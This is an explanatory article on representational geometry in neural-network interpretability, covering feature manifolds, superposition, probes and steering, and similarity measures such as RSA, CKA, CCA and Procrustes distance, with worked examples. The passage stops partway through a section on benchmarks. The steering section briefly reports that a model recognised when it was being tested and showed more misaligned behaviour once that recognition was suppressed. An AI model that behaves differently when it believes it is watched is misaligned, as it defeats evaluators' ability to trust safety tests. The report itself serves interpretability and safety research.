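# Representational geometry: explaining neural networks by the shape of their representations instead of by individual features

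## What it means to describe a whole representation space

The representational geometry of a neural network is the set of distances, angles and shapes that its internal states form across a collection of inputs. Researchers study it to explain what a network does, such as how a language model gets from "two days from Monday" to "Wednesday". A more common approach looks for the individual parts that carry a fact or drive a behaviour. Both approaches belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. It is an open question whether describing the shape explains behaviour better than listing the parts, and the answer depends a good deal on what "better" means.

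### Activations as points

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer. It keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. Layers compute these updates with attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and blocks of neurons, where each neuron outputs a single number.

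A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space. If a model reads seven sentences that differ only in the day they mention, its activations at the day's name in one layer give seven points. With many sentences for each day, an experimenter would average each day's activations to get a single point, called a centroid. The representation space is the space the activations lie in, together with the whole set of activations.

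Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for a picture. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar arrangement in real language models. The weekday is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents. A feature is one-dimensional if a single direction in the space is enough to represent it. The weekday needs two directions, so it is multidimensional. But once we know the circle, we can locate each day on it with one number, the angle. The circle is a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which the values of a concept lie. Its intrinsic dimension is one, although the plane that contains it has two dimensions.

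Now suppose two neurons supply the two coordinates. The table gives the first neuron's value for each day before and after a 140-degree clockwise rotation of the whole picture.

| Day | Neuron 1 | Neuron 1 after the turn | Distance from Monday, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
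| Friday | −0.90 | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.46 | 1.56 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.98 | 0.87 |

An experimenter who recorded only this neuron would call it a Monday neuron in the first case and a Thursday neuron in the second. Every coordinate has changed, but the distances between points are the same, as they are under any rotation. A rotation is a matrix *R* for which *RᵀR* is the identity, so the squared distance between two rotated points, (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*RᵀR*(*x* − *y*), equals the squared distance between the original ones. The network's output can also stay the same. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, replacing *W* with *WRᵀ* gives the same result on the rotated activation. Two networks can therefore behave identically while their individual neurons look quite different.

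The warning about coordinates applies most strongly to places like the residual stream, which the layers read mainly through matrix multiplications. It is weaker inside a transformer's blocks of neurons, where the model passes each number separately through a nonlinear function. That operation depends on the axes, so a single neuron there may be a real unit of the computation.

Engels and colleagues define features in a way that does not depend on the choice of axes. A feature is a function that assigns a short list of numbers to each input in some subset of inputs. A multidimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of those numbers splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, since a model could store them as two independent quantities. The two coordinates of a point on a circle cannot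 be independent, because each restricts the values that the other can take.

### Two explanations of one behaviour

When a model is asked what day comes two days after Monday, one way to explain its answer is to list the components that produce it: neurons, attention heads, layers, or the learned sparse features described below. For example, one attention head might copy the day to the end of the sentence, another might bring in the number, and certain later neurons might respond to the combination and raise the score for "Wednesday". Researchers call such a set of connected components a circuit.

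In the geometric explanation, the days lie on a circle in calendar order, "two" corresponds to a rotation of two sevenths of the circle, and the point where the rotation ends determines the model's answer. This explanation doesn't identify the head or neuron that performs the rotation, but a list of heads and neurons alone doesn't explain why the same mechanism should work for all seven days. The two accounts can both be true, and the dispute is over which explains more.

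Listing a network's components is difficult because of superposition, which lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. An activation space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at a time, the network can give each one its own nearly perpendicular direction with only slight interference. A single neuron then helps represent many unrelated features. Engels and colleagues extend the superposition hypothesis by letting each feature occupy a small subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single line.

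A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model meant to undo superposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of dictionary entries used. Researchers then treat each entry as a candidate feature and as a component from which to build circuits. But an SAE feature is itself a pattern across many neurons, so the distinction between the two styles is less sharp than their advocates sometimes suggest. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which borrows methods from brain research, describes Anthropic's work on such features as a shift from individual neurons to groups of them.

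### Tools for reading and changing activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. It can reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three for plotting. A shape that spreads along directions with less variation may not appear in a plot of the first two components.

A probe is a simple model, often a single matrix, that learns to predict a quantity, such as the day of the week, from a network's activations. *Multilevel Interpretability* repeats a warning from neuroscience that decoding information from a population of neurons may not show that the population uses it. Similarly, a probe can predict the weekday from activations that have no influence on the network's answer.

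Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, replace all or part of an activation with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes to match. In ablation, they set a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs. Researchers often combine the two. Engels and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane and set the rest to its average, because the model might otherwise compute the answer from a second copy of the information elsewhere in the vector.

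Steering changes a model's behaviour by moving an activation to a chosen place during a run. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They used a single direction and needed no circuit, curve or surface, so the result supports work on representations in general more than geometry in particular.

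### The population view in neuroscience

The idea of explaining a system through its whole space of states came to AI partly from brain research. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after the reflex researcher Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, explains it by representational spaces that populations of neurons implement, and by movement within those spaces or transformations between them.

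Both sides accept that single cells and populations matter, but they disagree about which directly explains cognition. When a ball breaks a window, its speed on impact directly explains the break, and the throw explains it only indirectly, by explaining the speed. Hopfieldians think the brain's wiring is like the throw because it explains cognition only through the activity of populations.

Barack and Krakauer illustrate this with a memory experiment in which monkeys saw two images, one after the other, and later had to recognise or recall them while researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the population's activity, meaning the number of independent ways it could vary, and found that it was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes than on trials they got right. The errors are therefore explained by a property of the whole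 space that no single cell has. Single cells with a clear job are harder to explain on this view, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. Barack and Krakauer answer that such responses arise from the population's solution to the problem of tracking position. That may be right, but it has to be shown for each case, and a Sherringtonian can reverse the explanation by asking which connections gave the population its shape.

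*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) attributes the popularity of the population view to new instruments that record many neurons at once. It describes individual neurons, on this view, as linear projections of one shared space. Each neuron's activity therefore gives only partial information about the state, as the weekday table illustrates. Neuroscientists also have a practical reason to work with populations, because they measure only a sample of cells or measure them indirectly. That reason doesn't apply to artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit exactly, but the conceptual reason still applies because each unit's activity is only one projection of the state.

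Neuroscientists had not settled the matter when the idea reached AI. Barack and Krakauer were both speakers at CCN's 2023 public debate, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. In a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Andy Zou likened work on circuits to the Sherringtonian view and representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns across many neurons, to the Hopfieldian view.

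### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and weak, nonlinear connections between them. They think AI researchers should therefore begin with high-level regularities, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

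Its strongest argument is about length. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could presumably be far smaller. A short explanation also leaves out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious objection to explaining an entire model in a few sentences, but a weaker one to explaining a single task. It also applies to geometry, since a circle is a very short description that omits exceptions too.

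The essay adds that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that organisation matters more than any one part. But redundancy would produce the same result. If two components can do the same job, removing one changes little, and a list containing both may still be the correct explanation.

Those who study components have several replies. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists continue to study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a good argument that experiments on networks are easy to run and exact, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanations will be short. Potts also concedes that he can't point to a clear success story in AI safety.

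*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treated work on components as a foundation, with superposition to be solved before turning to scale. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing after others had moved to less ambitious goals, maintains in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers are finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the model. He argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when outside evidence cannot distinguish between competing hypotheses. This knowledge has an advantage over a map of activations, since several mechanisms could produce the same map.

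A third possibility is that the opposition arises partly from which part of the network one examines. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) follows signals along connections over many steps. Local connections can add up to routes that spread across the network, and processing looks localised where many routes converge on a few nodes. This is plausible, but a researcher with limited time still has to decide which description to work out first.

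### Four yardsticks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress by how accurately and how sparsely they reconstructed activations. Those scores improved, but the team learned little from them about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. A clear picture of a circle in a representation space deserves the same suspicion as a good reconstruction score. Four tests help to decide whether a feature-based or geometric account explains behaviour.

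An explanation drawn from some of a model's answers should predict its other answers, including the wrong ones. Engels and colleagues tested the language model Mistral 7B on all 49 combinations of a weekday and a delay of one to seven days, and it answered 31 correctly. The explanation "the model adds days correctly" therefore makes the wrong prediction for the other 18, even if it comes with an elegant account of the geometry or circuit involved.

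Researchers can test an account of a representation by using it to predict the effect of an intervention. If the model uses the circle to represent the day of the week, then moving the activation from Monday's place to Thursday's should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Saturday. An account based on components leads to other predictions, such as which head a researcher must remove to break the answer, and what the model will output instead. This test exposes accounts that merely describe a correlation. It is most informative when the researcher commits to the prediction beforehand and the two accounts' predictions differ.

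If two accounts predict equally well, the shorter one is preferable. One plane and a rule for adding angles looks much shorter than a table of 49 answers or a long list of neurons. But a fair comparison has to count everything each account needs to work. For the plane, that includes the two directions that define it, each with as many numbers as the activation has, and the mechanism that turns the circle, if the account claims to explain the calculation. For a list of components, it includes their connections and the conditions under which each one acts.

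**Transfer across prompts and models.** Many explanations of neural networks hold only for the inputs on which researchers found them. AI Frontiers cites work on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did the job less well. It also cites a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Geometry seems easier to compare between models than individual neurons are. Neuron 512 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, but both networks have distances between their representations of the seven weekdays. Researchers can compare these distances with a representational similarity measure, which scores how alike two representation spaces are on the same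 inputs. A high score shows that the arrangements match, but researchers need a further experiment to tell whether the two models use them in the same way.

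## Measures that compare whole representation spaces

A representational similarity measure compares two layers, which can come from the same network or from different ones and can have different numbers of neurons. The researcher records both layers' activations on the same *n* inputs in two tables, *X* for the first layer and *Y* for the second. Each table has a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A language model computes activations at every token, so the researcher has to reduce each text to a single row, for example by averaging over its tokens. The researcher then subtracts each column's average, so that the points given by each table's rows are centred on the origin.

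The two tables' rows match but their columns don't, and the tables may not have the same number of columns, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. One solution is to work out how the inputs relate to each other within each space and then compare those relations. Another is to align the two spaces as closely as possible.

The choice matters even in a small example. Suppose two networks with two neurons each process the same four inputs, A, B, C and D. In the first network, the activations are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a square. In the second, the first neuron's values are doubled, so the activations are (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a diamond twice as wide as it is tall. Both sets of points are already centred.

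### Correlating distances

Neuroscientists who compare two brains don't know which neuron in one corresponds to which neuron in the other. In 2008 Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which avoids the problem by comparing distances. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in each space, which gives two *n* × *n* matrices. These are symmetric, so only the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal are needed. RSA is the correlation between the two lists of entries:

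RSA(*X*, *Y*) = corr(‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖, ‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖), taken over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a general recipe with an inner function that compares two inputs and an outer function that compares the two lists. Researchers can change either one. The outer function is often Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. The square and the diamond have these distances:

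| Pair of inputs | Square | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A (sides) | 1.41 each | 2.24 each |
| A–C (diagonal) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| B–D (diagonal) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The average distance is 1.61 in the square and 2.49 in the diamond. To compute the Pearson correlation, we multiply each pair's deviations from these two averages and add the six products, which gives 0.597. The squared deviations add up to 0.458 for the square and 2.778 for the diamond, and the square root of their product is 1.127. The score is 0.597/1.127, or 0.53.

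For Spearman correlation, we rank each shape's distances from shortest to longest and give tied distances the average of their ranks. In the square, the four sides have rank 2.5 and the two diagonals 5.5. In the diamond, B–D has rank 1, the sides 3.5 and A–C 6. We then multiply each distance's deviations from the average rank, 3.5, in the two shapes. The sides contribute nothing because their rank in the diamond is the average. A–C contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5 and B–D contributes 2 × (−2.5) = −5, so the score is 0.

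Rotating either space leaves all distances unchanged. Scaling a space uniformly multiplies all its distances by the same factor, which changes neither correlation. Stretching it in one direction does change the score. RSA therefore assumes that distances between activations are meaningful but the choice of axes and the overall scale are not. With Spearman correlation, it also assumes that only the order of the distances matters.

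### Correlating directions

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling introduced in 1936, looks for matching directions instead. It finds one direction in each space such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions with the strongest remaining correlation, under the condition that positions along them are uncorrelated with positions along the first pair, and so on. The number of correlations, *p*, is the width of the narrower layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give two ways to summarise them, the average correlation and the average squared correlation. The second can be written as

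CCA(*X*, *Y*) = (*ρ*₁² + … + *ρₚ*²)/*p* = ‖*Q_Yᵀ Q_X*‖²/*p*

The columns of *Q_X* are perpendicular, have length 1, and span the same space as the columns of *X*, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, the first neuron's values are (1, 0, −1, 0) in one network and (2, 0, −2, 0) in the other, which correlate perfectly. The second neuron's values are the same in both networks. Both correlations are 1, so CCA gives 1.00.

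CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either space, including rotation, uniform scaling, and stretching or shearing in any direction. As with the rotations in the previous section, the next layer's weights can undo any such map, so it seems natural to count the space before and after the map as the same representation.

Kornblith and colleagues have two objections to CCA. First, stretching a representation changes how the network trains. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of large variation, so the amount of variation along a direction is a consistent result of training, and CCA discards it. Second, they prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation whose width is at least the number of inputs, as long as the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Similarly,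 a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA cannot distinguish between triangles. The same applies to the average activations for the seven days of the week in two language models. Once centred, these span at most six dimensions. If they span all six in both models, CCA gives 1.00 whether the days form a circle, a line or a random scatter.

SVCCA, from a 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues, is meant to make CCA more robust. It first applies PCA to each space, keeps just enough principal components to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA to those components. This removes many directions that may contain little but noise. An invertible linear map therefore leaves the score unchanged only if it doesn't change which subspace is kept. In the diamond, the horizontal direction accounts for 80% of the variance and the vertical for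 20%, so a 99% threshold keeps both and SVCCA also gives 1.00.

### Comparing tables of dot products

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure that allows for rotation but takes account of size. It begins, like RSA, with an *n* × *n* table for each network, but the entries are dot products between activations. The table for the first network is *XXᵀ* and the table for the second is *YYᵀ*. If we write out each table as one long list of numbers, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

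CKA(*X*, *Y*) = tr(*XXᵀYYᵀ*)/(‖*XXᵀ*‖ ‖*YYᵀ*‖) = ‖*YᵀX*‖²/(‖*XᵀX*‖ ‖*YᵀY*‖)

The second form compares every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, which is equivalent to comparing the inputs' dot products. It needs only small matrices when the layers are narrow. For the square and the diamond, *YᵀX* has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 4² + 2² = 20. The diagonal entries are 2 and 2 for *XᵀX*, and 8 and 2 for *YᵀY*. The denominator is therefore √8 × √68 = 23.32, and CKA is 20 / 23.32 = 0.86.

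Kornblith and colleagues also show how CKA relates to CCA. Let *uᵢ* be the principal axes of the first table, with eigenvalues *λᵢ* giving the variance along each, and let *vⱼ* and *μⱼ* be the same for the second. CCA sums the squared overlaps (*uᵢ* · *vⱼ*)² with equal weight. CKA weights each squared overlap by *λᵢμⱼ*, then rescales the sum. Agreement along directions in which both networks vary a lot therefore counts for much more in CKA than agreement along directions in which they vary little.

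The score is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but changes under other linear maps. Using it therefore assumes that directions with more variance are more important. That is often reasonable, but the score can hide a small part of the representation that strongly affects the output.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was in the same position. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. The figure for CCA was 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how they averaged the correlations, and the best version of SVCCA reached 15.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well. So the test is good evidence that CCA fails on wide convolutional layers,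 but it doesn't show that CKA is better everywhere.

CKA has since become the usual choice. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard in machine learning. *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on compressing text representations, describes CCA as fragile and computationally demanding for very wide layers. The "kernel" in CKA's name refers to the option to replace the dot product with another function, such as one that emphasises small distances, but researchers almost always use the plain dot product, according to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025).

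### Rotating one space onto the other

Procrustes distance answers a more physical question: how far apart are the two sets of points after we turn one of them to fit the other as closely as possible? Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, adapted it from the statistical study of shapes. If the layers differ in width, the researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower table. The distance is

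*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖, where *Q* is any rotation or reflection

The minimum can be computed exactly as *d*² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2*s*, where *s* is the sum of the singular values of *XᵀY*. In the example, ‖*X*‖² is 4, ‖*Y*‖² is 10 and *s* is 4 + 2 = 6, so *d*² is 2 and the distance is about 1.41. No rotation improves the fit, because the two figures already line up. All the distance comes from A and C, which are each one unit further out in the diamond.

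This distance changes when one network's activations are all scaled up by the same factor. A second version is unaffected by overall size because it measures the angle whose cosine is *s*/(‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖). Here the cosine is 6/(2 × √10) = 0.95, and the angle is about 18 degrees.

Williams and colleagues chose these forms because they obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from network 1 to network 3 is never more than the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3. The usual forms of CCA, CKA and RSA don't guarantee this, but the inverse cosine of a CKA score does. The inequality matters when clustering thousands of networks, because without it two networks could both be close to a third yet far from each other.

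The transformations allowed for *Q* also determine how strict the comparison is. If *Q* can only reorder the columns, each neuron must be matched with one in the other network, so the measure is close to a comparison of individual neurons. If *Q* can be any rotation, the measure is the ordinary Procrustes distance. Applying the same procedure after rescaling each space so that it varies equally in all directions gives a version of CCA.

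### Why the scores disagree

The table lists the results for the square and the diamond, and the changes to a space that leave each score unchanged.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Square and diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.00 |
| SVCCA (99%) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged if the same subspace is kept | 1.00 |
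| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.86 |
| RSA, Pearson | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.53 |
| RSA, Spearman | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | 1.41 (identical = 0) |
| Procrustes angle | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 18° (identical = 0°) |

These results are all correct for the same eight points. The two networks differ only by a stretch. CCA is unaffected by stretching, so it shows no difference. CKA is affected by the stretch, but it gives the most weight to the large dot products involving A and C, which both networks place opposite each other.

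RSA with Pearson correlation gives a lower score because it subtracts the average distance first, leaving only the contrast between sides and diagonals. In the square both diagonals are longer than the sides, but in the diamond only one is. Spearman correlation then reduces this contrast to ranks. B–D goes from joint longest to shortest, and the score is 0. A small change in the stretch factor can change the Spearman score sharply. If we stretch the square by a factor of 1.70 instead of 2, B–D is still slightly longer than the sides and the score is 0.98. At 1.74 it is slightly shorter and the score is 0. CKA only falls from 0.90 to 0.89 between those two points.

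The gap between the RSA and CKA scores comes from two small choices. Squaring the distances before correlating them raises the Pearson score from 0.53 to 0.56. If we then subtract the row and column averages from each matrix of squared distances and take the cosine between the results, we get exactly the CKA score of 0.86. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) rely on this equivalence to apply their CKA results to RSA in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*.

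*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how similarly different people's brains responded in each region as they looked at scenes. Switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation hardly changed the pattern across regions, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.99. CKA agreed with Pearson RSA at 0.91, but it gave relatively higher scores to one visual area and lower scores to early visual areas. The choice of measure can therefore affect a conclusion about a particular region even when the overall maps agree.

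There is also a theoretical argument that comparing whole spaces and comparing individual neurons should often lead to the same conclusion. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map and a shift turn one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match except for scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron's nonlinearity in the first of those layers, then the networks must also be strongly aligned at that layer. The intuition is that a nonlinear function bends the space along each neuron's axis, and the locations of those bends can still be detected after a linear map.

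The theorem applies only to networks with no more neurons than they need, and large language models probably have more. It also doesn't cover the measures that researchers use most. Each neuron in the diamond network is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the square network, so the two networks are strongly aligned at this layer, but their CKA is only 0.86.

All of these measures use only activations, so even a perfect score can miss differences in how training changes the network. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) constructs pairs of tasks on which a network has identical representations, but training on one task changes the output layer in directions perpendicular to the changes from training on the other.

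### Describing a single space

Some geometric measures summarise one space without comparing it to another. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the activations spread over. If *λ₁*, *λ₂* and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

participation ratio = (*λ₁* + *λ₂* + …)²/(*λ₁*² + *λ₂*² + …)

The participation ratio is *k* if the variance is spread evenly over *k* directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one direction. The square's variances are in the proportion 2 to 2, so its ratio is 16/8 = 2. The diamond's are in the proportion 8 to 2, so its ratio is 100/68 = 1.47. These ratios also explain the CKA score. When one network's variance is spread evenly over *k* directions and the other's covers the same directions, linear CKA is √(PR/*k*), where PR is the second network's participation ratio. Here that is √(1.47/2), or 0.86.

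The participation ratio, which Chun and colleagues call an intrinsic dimensionality, differs from the intrinsic dimension defined in the previous section. Seven weekdays on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2, because a circle varies equally along both dimensions of its plane. The participation ratio depends only on variances, so it is the same for a circle and a filled disc.

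Manifold capacity describes how easily a linear classifier could sort categories in the space. A "manifold" here is the whole cloud of activations for one category, such as every sentence that mentions Monday, and not the curve that connects the days. Suppose a space of *N* dimensions contains *P* of these clouds, each randomly assigned one of two labels. A labelling is separable if a flat boundary through the origin can separate the clouds with one label from those with the other. When *N* is large, almost every labelling is separable below a certain value of *P*/*N*, and almost none are above it. That value is the capacity.

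If each cloud is a single point in general position, the capacity is 2, so 100 dimensions can support about 200 points. Larger clouds lower the capacity. In the extreme case, each cloud extends very far in *D* directions of its own, and the boundary has to run parallel to all of those directions to avoid cutting through a cloud. This constraint uses up *PD* of the *N* dimensions. Each remaining dimension can support two clouds, so *P* = 2(*N* − *PD*) and the capacity, *P*/*N*, is 2/(1 + 2*D*). For long line segments, *D* is 1 and the capacity falls from 2 to 2/3.

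High capacity means that the categories form compact clouds that vary in few directions. Like CCA, capacity stays the same under any invertible linear map, because the boundary can be transformed along with the clouds. As with a probe, a high value doesn't show that the network itself uses the categories.

### Too few inputs or too few neurons

Researchers estimate a similarity score from a sample of inputs and, with brain recordings, also from a sample of neurons. Both kinds of sampling can distort the score.

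With too few inputs, linear CKA can give unrelated networks high similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the sum of squared covariances between two independent sets of activations is positive on average. For standardised random data with *n* inputs and widths *d₁* and *d₂*, the average is *d₁d₂*/(*n* − 1). If both networks have width *d*, this gives a linear CKA score of roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). Two networks that produce pure noise would therefore score about 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs, and 0.89 when the width is eight times the number of inputs. Real activations have a lower baseline if their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but wider networks still tend to get higher scores even when their representations are no more similar. Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks learn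 more similar representations. The bias works in the same direction, so that result needs checking with a corrected score.

Part of the problem is that the usual calculation compares each input with itself. These comparisons fill the diagonals of *XXᵀ* and *YYᵀ* with large positive numbers, even when the networks have nothing in common. The standard correction, by Song and colleagues, sets both diagonals to zero and adjusts for centring. If *K* and *L* are the two tables without their diagonals, and **1** is a column of ones, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

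*h*(*K*, *L*) = [tr(*KL*) + (**1**ᵀ*K***1**)(**1**ᵀ*L***1**)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀ*KL***1**)/(*n* − 2)]/(*n*(*n* − 3))

The corrected score is *h*(*K*, *L*)/√(*h*(*K*, *K*) *h*(*L*, *L*)). Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be negative, as *MIRCID* (2026) notes in applying it to models of drug action. It also needs a reasonable number of inputs. It gives 1.00 for the square and the diamond because four inputs are too few to reveal the stretch once the matrices' diagonal entries are excluded.

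Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for chance similarity that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of one table, so that each input is paired with the activations for some other input, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 200 times, set the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero, and rescale the observed score so that a perfect match is still 1.

The same procedure also corrects for a second source of inflation. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the best match, which shows how high the best score gets by chance.

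They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that, as networks grow, those trained on images and those trained on text come to represent the world in the same way. The test covered 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Correction reduced the correlation between a pair's linear CKA score and the language model's performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

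A measure of how much the two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, while its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width. As models improve, they seem to agree more on which inputs are close together, but the evidence that their overall arrangements converge is much weaker. This is a warning for research on shapes such as circles, because two models can agree locally even if their representations have different global shapes.

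Too few neurons cause the opposite error. CKA's denominator compares each system with itself, so every recorded neuron meets its own copy there, but no neuron does so in the numerator. The denominator comes out too large and the score too small. Chun and colleagues estimate that after the correction for inputs, the expected score is the true one multiplied by

1/√((1 + (*γ₁* − 1)/*Q₁*)(1 + (*γ₂* − 1)/*Q₂*))

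where *γ₁* and *γ₂* are the participation ratios of the full populations and *Q₁* and *Q₂* are the numbers of neurons recorded. If both populations have a participation ratio of 300 and the experimenter records 200 neurons from each, a perfect match appears as a score of 0.40. Kang and colleagues trace the loss to the principal axes. With few neurons, the fainter axes of the sample point in nearly random directions and no longer overlap with the true ones.

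Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out every term that pairs a neuron with itself. Kang and colleagues instead estimate how far the axes have drifted and infer the original overlaps from that, which requires assuming how quickly the variances decline from one principal component to the next. Both corrections matter most for comparisons with brains. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so the number of inputs is usually the greater concern there.

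No correction removes the bias in CKA completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning a formula that is right on average for any sample size. An unbiased estimator does exist for the squared distance between the two centred tables of dot products, which leaves out CKA's division by their norms. With *M* inputs and *N₁* and *N₂* neurons, the error of this estimate depends on 1/*M* + 1/*N₁* + 1/*N₂* and doesn't grow as the inputs become more complex.

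Experimenters are therefore better off keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal. With 100 neurons from each system, increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 reduces that sum only from 0.030 to 0.020. However, the distance changes when one system's activations are uniformly larger, which CKA was designed to avoid. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their distance is better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

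## Tests of whether similar geometry means similar behaviour

Researchers often take a high similarity score as evidence that two networks work in the same way. To check this, they need pairs of networks whose similarity they already know from another source, such as the networks' outputs or training.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran an early test on BERT language models and ResNet image classifiers. They changed the random seed or altered the representations directly, then checked whether less similar representations also differed more in probe accuracy. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Procrustes distance generally followed the changes in behaviour better than CKA and a weighted form of CCA.

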